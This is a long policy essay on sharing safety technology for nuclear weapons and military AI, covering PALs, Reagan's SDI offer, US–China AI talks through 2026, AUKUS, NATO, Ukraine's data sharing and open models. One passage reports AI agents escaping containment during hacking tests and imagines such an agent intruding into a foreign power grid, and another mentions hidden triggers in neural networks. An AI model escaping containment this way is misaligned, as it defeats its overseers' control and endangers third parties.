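American and Chinese scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade before 1990, while the Americans and Russians had worked together for less than three years when they signed the warhead agreement. If trust was decisive, it must have come from joint work rather than from how long the scientists had known each other. That is plausible, since at the end of Hecker's 1994 visit the Chinese weapons scientist Du Xiangwan told him that "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction". But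 someone who knows the outcome can easily decide that one relationship was deep enough and another wasn't. A fairer test would be to have other researchers rate the relationships without knowing what was shared.

With four cases, all with the United States as the sender, it's also impossible to separate Ding's theory from the particular effects of American law and politics. The Cox committee's accusations could have ended an exchange about simple devices just as quickly. The theory seems most convincing as an account of how complex help reaches another country once the sender's government has agreed to give it, and less convincing as a full explanation of why the United States agreed to help Russia but not China.

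### The objections at the time

Officials who opposed sharing had several arguments, and some were good ones.

One concern was that locks might encourage a state to keep its weapons at a higher level of alert. China and Pakistan were believed to store many warheads apart from their missiles, which is a crude but effective way to prevent an unauthorised launch. A leader who trusts the locks may be more willing to mount the warheads and send the missiles to field units. Formal models include this kind of risk compensation, and the American experience makes it believable, because locks made it easier to leave bombs on allied aircraft that could take off at short notice. The argument is weaker if the recipient is going to raise its alert level anyway, since it will then disperse its weapons with or without good locks, and everybody should prefer that the weapons have them.

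American officials also worried about appearing to reward Pakistan for building a bomb. Washington had imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests, and help with the warheads would have suggested that a country could defy the NPT and be treated as a legitimate nuclear power a few years later. It seems unlikely that any government would build nuclear weapons just to get help securing them. Recognition is a stronger incentive, and a public agreement on warhead safety would have given Pakistan some.

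Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off-switch. The fear was reasonable, since a PAL is designed to stop a weapon from working, and a buyer who couldn't have designed it would struggle to prove that only the buyer's codes control it. Discovering an off-switch during a crisis could also be dangerous, because a government that suspects its deterrent has been disabled has good reason to panic. Sharing only the concept avoids the problem. The recipient builds its own lock, so it knows what is in it, though the lock may be worse.

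Secrecy was a further obstacle, because explaining exactly how modern American PALs resist tampering would also help a potential thief bypass them.

The exchanges that went ahead gave both countries information. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports in its journal that later visitors learned enough about the site's geology and tunnels for the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. The Chinese learned about accounting for nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. Both governments could regard this as a good trade, but because each side gained such information, a suspicious official might see a safety exchange as an intelligence operation.

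### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In March 1983, Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat to their second-strike capability, because a defence that couldn't stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted such defences for that reason.

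Reagan thought sharing would remove the threat. At the Geneva summit on 20 November 1985, he told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share its SDI research and that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check that nobody was developing offensive weapons. Gorbachev agreed that laboratories should be open, but only after a ban on space weapons. He also doubted that Reagan was sincere, because the United States didn't share its most advanced technology even with its allies. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985) documents include the American record of the meeting.

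Private records suggest that Reagan meant his offer to share missile defences. At a White House meeting on 12 June 1986, he said that the United States didn't want a first-strike capability but that "the Soviets probably will not believe us", according to the National Security Council's minutes, *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986). Under his written guidance, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, each side would continue its research and invite the other to watch when it was ready to test a defence. Neither would deploy anything until they had agreed on missile reductions. Once tests had shown that the system worked, its owner would share it with the other side, and eventually with "all responsible nations of the world".

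Reagan's staff found it difficult to turn this into a plan. George Keyworth, his former science adviser, had proposed that the two countries jointly control defences in space. In July 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a study by several agencies had found this unsuitable. Joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly interfere with the system or learn how to defeat it. The study identified other options, from sharing research results to sharing the technology itself, but any scheme had to fit existing American policy on technology transfer and be "invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures". It's hard to see how sharing the working parts of a defence could meet both conditions.

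The best-known exchange took place at the Reykjavik summit on the afternoon of 11 October 1986. Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He added that if the Soviets developed something better, they could give it to the Americans. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution", which he did not expect. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

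Those words come from an American notetaker's third-person summary of the conversation, so versions that print them as direct speech make them look more exact than they are. Their meaning is clear enough, and it matches what Gorbachev had said in Geneva.

Reagan tried again the next morning. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records him saying that the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would threaten nobody. That afternoon the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate their strategic nuclear weapons within ten years. The State Department's record of the last session shows that the talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI tests to laboratories and Reagan refused. Gorbachev might have found tests outside the laboratory less frightening if he had believed the promise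 to share, though his disbelief didn't cause the collapse on its own.

### Why Gorbachev had no reason to believe it

Gorbachev's remark about milk factories reflected the restrictions Western governments had maintained on exports to the Soviet bloc since the early Cold War. If the United States wouldn't sell fairly ordinary industrial equipment, the Soviet Union could hardly expect it to hand over the most advanced military system in the world. Relaxing controls on a few less sensitive goods first might have helped, because the United States would have made a real concession and the Soviet Union could have checked whether the deliveries arrived.

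The timing of the offer was also a problem. Reagan gave up nothing by making the promise in 1986, but he had to leave office in January 1989. A later president would have to keep the promise once the United States had a working shield and would lose its advantage by sharing it. A treaty would have bound Reagan's successors only up to a point, since even the ABM Treaty allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. The United States left the treaty this way in 2002, under President George W. Bush.

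It was also unclear what the Soviet Union would receive. In February 1987, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Secretary of State George Shultz reminded his colleagues that the offer was to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology", meaning that a world without ballistic missiles would benefit everyone. At the same meeting, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some". When he asked Reagan whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead with an international version of the defence, Reagan said, "Hell no!" Gorbachev had guessed correctly that Reagan's government had not agreed on what the President was promising.

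Even a reliable promise to share SDI might have been worth little to Gorbachev, who said at Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would not build a defence of its own and would answer SDI in some other way. If the two sides kept some missiles, copies of the American system would also have helped Soviet engineers find its weaknesses, which is why Poindexter's colleagues were nervous. The United States would therefore have had the strongest reasons to break its promise if both sides kept missiles, which is also when the Soviet Union would most have needed it to keep that promise.

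The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so nobody found out whether it would have shared it. The warhead exchange with Russia avoided most of these problems because it dealt with methods that already existed. After every meeting, each side could see whether the other had contributed anything, and could stop if it hadn't.

### Is there a permissive action link for AI?

Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which he served, took up the idea in 2021. The idea is attractive because, if engineers could find a component that makes military AI safer without making it more capable, the United States could give it to China or Russia without losing anything.

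Something like a PAL is possible for AI that is already in the field. An army could encrypt the model on an interceptor drone so that the onboard chip loads it only after receiving that day's code. A militia that captured the drone would have a camera and an airframe but no working recognition model. This lock is useful, but it protects only the copy on that drone. Locking each weapon works well for nuclear arms because making another one requires scarce material and a large industry. But somebody who steals an unencrypted copy of an AI model from its developer can run it on other hardware without the lock.

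PALs also solve only part of the problem. They prevent unauthorised use, but many of the accidents that worry researchers would happen while authorised people were using the system as intended. The crews in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 were authorised to operate their missiles, and a code wouldn't have corrected their misplaced trust in the system. The closer nuclear comparison is with the engineering that stops a warhead from exploding in a fire, the sort of complex safety work that Americans and Russians discussed in the 1990s.

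For AI, that kind of work includes testing and verification. An essay published by CSIS (2025) and reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) discusses techniques for proving that an AI system won't fail under standard operating conditions. According to the essay, this is becoming possible for some classes of problem, and a shared understanding of the techniques could support agreements on AI in nuclear command systems. But missing technical detail and poor terminology often hinder useful discussion. Verification is therefore a possible subject for cooperation, but not a finished component that one government could hand to another. Unlike a PAL, it can also help the recipient build more capable AI.

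Software seems at first to belong with Ding's simple devices, because a recipient can run a program without meeting its author. Some safety measures, such as requiring two people to approve a strike, are even simpler, and a government could announce them in a speech, as McNaughton did with the locks. But competent armies already know most ideas this simple, so telling a rival that it can encrypt its models, for example, would add very little.

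The knowledge that rivals lack is probably closer to the complex case. Suppose one state gives another its program for testing drone-recognition models. The program counts errors, but the recipient still has to choose images that resemble its own battlefields, decide which errors could start a war, and work out why the model fails in snow. People who have done this before know which results to distrust. To teach that, they would have to look at the recipient's model and data, and the recipient would learn a good deal about theirs, much as warhead engineers would learn about each other's work.

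The fear of hidden off-switches also applies to AI, and may be worse there. An engineer can take a mechanical lock apart to check it, but nobody can yet inspect the millions of numbers in a neural network and be sure that no hidden trigger will make it fail. A state would therefore be unwise to put a rival's model into its weapons, and would do better to accept a description of the method and train its own.

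General skill in testing AI models is easier to share than warhead designers' knowledge was. Those designers worked in a few closed institutes, so almost no tacit knowledge moved between countries unless governments arranged it. AI researchers publish much of their work, and many have studied or worked abroad, so their general testing skill spreads without an official exchange. Experience of fitting models into weapons and command systems is harder to get, because armed forces and their suppliers keep much of it secret.

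If that experience needs the kind of trust Ding describes, the United States and China have little of it to draw on. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) describes how American universities and laboratories worked with Chinese agencies on nuclear risk between 2014 and 2020. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped bring experts from both countries together near Beijing in July 2026. The Americans and Russians started with physics experiments unrelated to warheads. American and Chinese engineers who work on military AI could begin in a similar way, perhaps by testing civilian drones or air traffic software. But the nuclear record suggests that they would need to work together for some years before either government let them work on weapons together.

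## Who shares military AI with whom today?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed military AI several times since 2024, but engineers from the two countries don't work together on it. Dozens of other states have joined declarations on how armed forces should use AI. Allies share the most, including combat footage and trained models.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology advisers from the White House and the State Department. The Foreign Ministry official in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese team. Each side explained its approach to AI risks. The Americans then complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no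 joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The leaders achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CNAS says this took a year of difficult diplomacy. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so the statement required little of it, but Beijing had not joined such a statement before. The statement covers the order to launch but not the software that informs it. If a program wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and a president retaliates, a human has still controlled the decision. Neither government offered to show the other how its command system works.

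Official contact then lapsed. China suggested AI as an area for cooperation when Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but according to CNAS the two leaders didn't discuss it in depth and nothing followed.

Unofficial talks continued in November 2025, when more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue that includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They used specific scenarios to discuss how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Participants in such meetings can't commit their governments to anything, but they can do some of the work on definitions before officials need them.

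When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and China's leader agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a few days later. They also adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the two governments define strategic stability differently. China's definition seems closer to the broad meaning, generally peaceful relations, than to the narrow one, which concerns incentives to strike first. The leaders could therefore announce progress on strategic stability without settling anything about nuclear forces or military AI.

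### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

Before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

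During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces said they would complete, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The ministry's text and the White House's fact sheet match closely on AI but differ in three places.

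| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. Read literally, "AI incident" would cover a collision caused by a drone boat's fairly simple steering program, but "SI incident" would not. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts may differ only in wording. But an officer on night duty would need to know what counts as an incident, and the American fact sheet doesn't define it.

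The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation also includes the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan connects this with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though the Chinese line is much broader. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stressed the limits of the arrangement, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

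*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. That seems a fair reading, provided the contact happens.

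### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the next talks would include an exchange of practices for testing AI models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

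Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.

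It's unclear whether the planned dialogue took place in November. The Straits Times described it as a Shenzhen dialogue, so officials may have held a session alongside the summit. But an understanding between two leaders doesn't show that specialists compared testing methods or that anyone activated an alert channel.

The November understanding is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. It's also weaker, because being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it. A commander who switches on a hundred interceptors has been involved in whatever they shoot down, even without approving each shot. If the understanding requires a person to approve each shot, it would conflict with existing defences such as the Phalanx, a naval gun that can engage incoming missiles automatically once its crew has enabled it. Nine days after the summit,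 neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In all these exchanges, the two governments have offered each other information but no technology. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were still arguing about AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen. Washington is trying to keep advanced AI hardware from China while promising to warn Beijing about accidents. The two policies are compatible because a warning that a model has malfunctioned doesn't help anyone build it. The planned exchange of testing practices comes closest to transferring technology.

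### Should Washington and Beijing go further?

The best reason for deeper talks is that they could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In the summer of 2026, four American companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped containment during tests of hacking skill, according to a summary of other research that CNAS published alongside its article. If such an agent broke into a Chinese power company, the American developer might know within hours that nobody had ordered it. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for preparation for war. With a working channel, the US government could admit the fault, name the affected machines and explain how to stop the program. China could check part of that message by seeing whether the instructions worked, which would make it more useful than a bare denial.

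Some former American officials want talks for a different reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that talking shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read this have good reason to send diplomats who know very little. If each side treats the talks as an intelligence operation, they can still prevent a misunderstanding, but they will probably produce few details about failed tests.

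CNAS answers two objections from American critics. The first is that diplomacy encourages the United States to accommodate Beijing. CNAS replies that the United States can also use talks to send firm messages, such as how it would respond to a particular act. This reply is convincing on that limited point, because a warning can't deter a rival that hasn't received it.

The other objection is that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping promises such as the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. CNAS replies that American diplomats can speak with authority because their country already has a policy on military AI. That explains why they would negotiate well, but not why China would comply. A better reply is that the current arrangements restrict no weapons, so China would have little to gain by cheating. The objection would be much stronger if the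 two countries later agreed to limit weapons.

A more practical problem is that Chinese officials don't always take American calls during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China also cancelled regular talks on maritime safety in August 2022, in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and resumed them only in April 2024.

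In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend those maritime talks as the model for AI talks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see practical value in it. The maritime talks support this, since they began in 1998 and have survived several crises, but they survived partly by stopping during those crises. A 20-month gap is tolerable for an annual meeting but not for an alert channel. The two governments could check with little effort whether their alert channel is more reliable than the talks by sending test alerts at random hours and recording how long each side takes to reply.

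They would also have to choose what to discuss. CNAS considers military AI the easiest part of the agenda to make progress on, because neither country wants accidental escalation, whereas their companies compete for markets and their political systems differ on surveillance. Writers at CISS in Beijing would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, including measures against AI-enabled cyber incidents. Both governments would probably find the Chinese proposal easier to accept because neither would have to discuss its own weapons. For the same reason, it would do less to reduce the risk of one army misreading another.

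Another gap is that Bessent and He both handle economic policy. Naval commanders would be the first to hear of a collision between two autonomous ships, but the agreed AI channel grew out of talks between trade negotiators. The military memorandum might cover such a collision if the two armed forces conclude it and include autonomous systems. The most useful next step would be a written list of the incidents that require a call and the names of the offices that make and receive it. Agreeing on this list would require little trust and reveal almost nothing, whereas comparing test results in detail would be a much larger step.

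### Declarations and resolutions

The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 asks endorsing states to review new weapons for legality, test military AI throughout its life and put senior officials in charge of its riskiest uses. CNAS counts 54 supporting countries besides the United States, slightly fewer than Horowitz does. Most American allies have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not.

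The declaration requires little openness towards other countries. States should make their methods, data sources and documentation "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning their own staff. They also promise to make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. A rival can therefore learn that a country has a testing policy, but not whether its drones passed the tests. An early draft said that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version leaves this out.

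The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Unlike the American declaration, these meetings have included China from the beginning. The same two countries also led a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

| Document | United States | China | Russia | What it asks states to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Joined | Stayed out | Stayed out | Appropriate information about implementation |
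| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Joined | Joined | Absent | Experience and good practice |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Absent | Good practice and lessons learned |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | In favour | In favour | Against | National views, for a report by the Secretary-General |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | Absent | Information on national oversight, where security allows |

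The REAIM series has lost support as its documents have become more specific. About sixty states endorsed the first two texts, but 35 of the 85 countries that attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, signed the third. The Dutch defence minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting ones that their adversaries don't. A promise to describe one's oversight arrangements "where security allows" barely limits weapons, so the United States and China may have refused to sign more because of their attitudes to such declarations than because of what this one required.

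China's choices in 2024 partly support that view. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower version of the same principle. The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul text covered all actions critical to informing that decision, which would include early-warning software. China may have objected to the Seoul text's wider scope as much as to the forum.

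The 2024 UN resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. It asked governments to send their views on military AI to the Secretary-General, whose 2025 report collected many of them. A year after the resolution, the Assembly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Written submissions offer modest transparency, but they're useful for small states that have no channel of their own to Washington or Beijing. A government can also compare what its neighbours have said about autonomous weapons with what they later buy.

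These forums probably have a small stabilising effect. They spread a shared vocabulary and give officials from many countries practice discussing testing and accountability. But nuclear powers don't learn from them how well a rival's systems work, and Russia, whose nuclear forces matter as much as anyone's, has mostly not taken part.

### Access to technology as a security demand

China and many developing states connect access to AI with the security of AI, which richer states tend to treat as separate subjects. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2021 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on exports of technology for peaceful purposes, which most Western governments opposed. China has an obvious interest in this argument, since American export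 controls are aimed mainly at it.

Poorer countries have a stronger argument for sharing. A government that buys a targeting system but has no engineers, test data or powerful computers has to trust the seller's account of its errors. If it signs a declaration that calls for rigorous testing, it can't carry out the tests. The 2024 UN resolution therefore calls for training and other help to narrow the gap between developed and developing countries. An army that can test what it buys is less likely to send a faulty drone across a border.

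Computers and courses for testing a model also help an army train a better one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attached conditions to help with peaceful nuclear technology, but the UN texts on military AI call for help without asking recipients for any comparable promise, and nobody has proposed inspectors. The lack of conditions makes these calls easier for states to vote for and for suppliers to ignore.

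### AUKUS: models and sonar data

Allies transfer technology as well as information. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, while Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy.

In April 2023 the three countries held a joint trial at Upavon in southern England, using a swarm of drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets, including tanks. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying. Retraining helps because a model that learned to recognise vehicles in the Australian outback may miss them under English trees. If an ally already has a model that works under trees, copying it is the quickest solution. The copy includes the weights, so this is full technology transfer. A later trial in Australia tested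 whether autonomous vehicles could keep working under electronic attack.

The three governments decide who may take part. Since September 2024, American rules have let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many defence items without a separate licence for each one. The United States keeps a list of technologies that this exemption doesn't cover. This arrangement is easier to police than an open-source release, but one careless member can weaken security for all three.

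Most published results of Pillar II's AI work concern trials, and the announcements give no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the models improved. The project that matters most for strategic stability involves sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop to detect submarines. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they would install common AI algorithms on several systems, including P-8 patrol aircraft, to process data from each country's sonobuoys. Recordings of foreign submarines are scarce, so three navies that pool theirs can train a better model than any of them could alone.

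Those foreign submarines could include the ones that carry Chinese and Russian nuclear missiles. A better sonar model helps the allies protect convoys and aircraft carriers, but Beijing may see it as further progress towards finding the submarines it relies on for nuclear deterrence. That progress is probably small, because an aircraft drops a limited number of buoys over a limited area, and Horowitz's doubts about searching a whole ocean apply here too. But Chinese planners can't measure it, because the allies share information about the model's performance with each other and not with China.

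### NATO: common rules and common software

NATO has 32 members with very different armies, so much of its work on AI concerns common rules. Its defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (Cai and Zhang, 2025) describes the strategy as an effort to build collective capability in areas such as command and cyber defence through principles of responsible use. These principles include lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 NATO also set up a board to help turn them into practical standards.

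If Poland and Germany follow common standards, testing their drone-recognition models on the same images and counting errors in the same way, a German commander can judge whether to rely on a Polish system. Otherwise, each army has to repeat the other's tests or trust its systems blindly. Published principles may also slightly reassure a rival. Test results would reassure it more, but NATO has good reasons to keep them secret.

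In March 2025 the alliance also bought a common system for its operational command, a version of Maven from the American company Palantir. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Members still decide what intelligence to contribute and who may see it. Officers from different countries who use the same software see the same picture, so they are less likely to act on contradictory reports. But they can also all make the same mistake. If the program wrongly reported a Russian missile unit moving towards the border, five armies relying on it could seem to confirm the report, whereas armies using different programs could contradict it.

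NATO and Ukraine each gain from their cooperation. A joint centre that opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025 studies the war's lessons for both. Vivdych describes an early-warning model for Russian drone attacks that uses Ukrainian combat records no NATO member could have collected itself.

### Ukraine: lending data without giving it away

Ukraine is a rare case of a poorer country that has data its richer partners need. It has more recent footage of drone warfare than any of them, and through Avengers AI Labs it lets outside developers train models on this footage without giving them copies.

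Ukraine chooses which developers can train models on its footage and can withdraw permission later, but withdrawal affects only future training. If a developer has already taken away a trained model, Ukraine can't remove what the model learned from the footage. The model becomes less valuable as Russia changes its drones and tactics, and this is probably a stronger control than any contract.

The results so far look promising but rest mostly on Ukrainian figures. The defence ministry reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies use its data room. Its claims about autonomous interceptors are plausible, since Ukraine can see in combat whether an interceptor works. But they don't show how much the shared data contributed, because better cameras and more experienced crews could also have improved the results. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the Ukrainian footage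 and compare how often each version misses.

Helping a country shoot down attack drones seems unlikely to threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent, and it may reduce the pressure on Ukraine to escalate in response to attacks on its cities. But a model that recognises aircraft on the ground could threaten one. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that some drones switched to AI guidance when they lost their signal. Nothing indicates that foreign partners supplied the AI. Still, the attack shows how quickly a seemingly tactical skill, such as finding a plane in a camera image, can be used against a nuclear force.

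### How allied sharing looks to a rival

Sharing military AI among allies can make weapons safer for the people near them. Three armies that exchange incident reports find faults sooner than one army alone, and allies with compatible systems are less likely to shoot at each other by mistake. In a crisis, they are also less likely to send an adversary contradictory signals.

The same exchange leaves the rival facing opponents that learn from each other's mistakes. China has accused AUKUS of fuelling an arms race since the pact was announced. The submarines drew most of the anger, but the sonobuoy project gives Beijing a reason to worry about Pillar II as well. China may respond by sharing more with Russia, or by building more missiles in case some of its submarines become easier to find. Either response would offset some of the security the allies gain from better software.

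Cai and Zhang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, think that countries such as Japan and Australia create mutual dependence when they develop AI and share data with the United States. More governments then control some part of the technology, so each can restrain the others. But they also think the spread of military AI leaves leaders less time to decide. The restraining effect is plausible, since Australia could in principle refuse to supply recordings for an operation it opposed. An ally seems less likely to refuse in the first hour of a crisis, when refusing would matter most.

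Race models suggest that the effect of allies pooling data depends on who is ahead. If pooling extends the allies' lead, they can spend longer on testing, and a rival with little hope of catching up may stop cutting corners. If it only brings them level with a rival that was ahead, both sides have more reason to hurry. Nobody outside the programmes knows who leads in AI that could track missile submarines, so it isn't clear which case applies there.

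The allies could reduce some of the alarm without ending their cooperation by telling Beijing and Moscow which tasks a shared system performs, or by promising to keep their patrol aircraft away from certain waters in peacetime. A rival could use radar to check where the aircraft fly. It would also be worth promising that a model trained on Ukrainian footage won't guide drones towards nuclear bombers, but Russia couldn't check this and, after June 2025, would have little reason to believe it.

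## How does military AI spread, and what does openness add?

The AUKUS countries and Ukraine's partners get military AI because a government decided to share it with them. Many other users get it without asking a government, by downloading, buying or stealing it, hiring people who know how it works, or training their own models on its outputs. A decision to be more open may add very little if a rival or an armed group is already supplied through these routes, but it may add a lot if not.

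### Free models and free autopilots

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They built ChatBIT from Llama, an open-weight language model from the American company Meta, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report. They trained a small version, Llama 13B, further on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. The researchers didn't specify exactly what the army would use it for.

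Meta's licence banned military use. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, notes that such bans are hard to enforce because anyone with a model can modify it. Days after the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meanwhile, China's armed forces were getting good models from Chinese companies. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous support vehicle powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

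Drone software spreads the same way. An autopilot compares a drone's position and tilt with its planned route many times a second and adjusts the motors. Hobbyists began writing ArduPilot, one of the most popular autopilots, in the late 2000s, and anyone can download it. Its developers promise not to knowingly help turn it into a weapon, but its licence allows any use. Footage of Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases showed ArduPilot's control screen.

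ArduPilot saved Ukraine from writing its own flight program, but the attack also took about 18 months of planning, hidden trucks and a way to control the drones from far away. IISS's *UAVs* (2026) describes how both armies also fly relay drones at the front, which repeat the control signal so that attack drones don't lose it near the ground. Downloading software doesn't provide this equipment or the crews to operate it.

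### Sales and arms exports

Technology companies sell armies many of the same services they sell to other customers. UNDEF's *Tecnologías militares basadas en IA en Oriente Medio* reproduces a summary of research by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. According to the summary, Israeli and American companies provide Israel's armed forces with facial recognition and with cloud services for Lavender and the Gospel, two programs that help choose targets. Some suppliers have removed bans on military use from their terms.

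A company that sells a service can withdraw it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after press reports that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere by then, so the withdrawal may have had little effect.

IISS considers Israel and the United States the most advanced users of military AI in the Middle East. Türkiye builds its own AI weapons, and the United Arab Emirates has invested in Israeli and American arms companies. Iran says it has AI-guided missiles, but nobody has verified this independently. Smaller states without an arms industry still depend on foreign suppliers for their drones, according to IISS's *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026).

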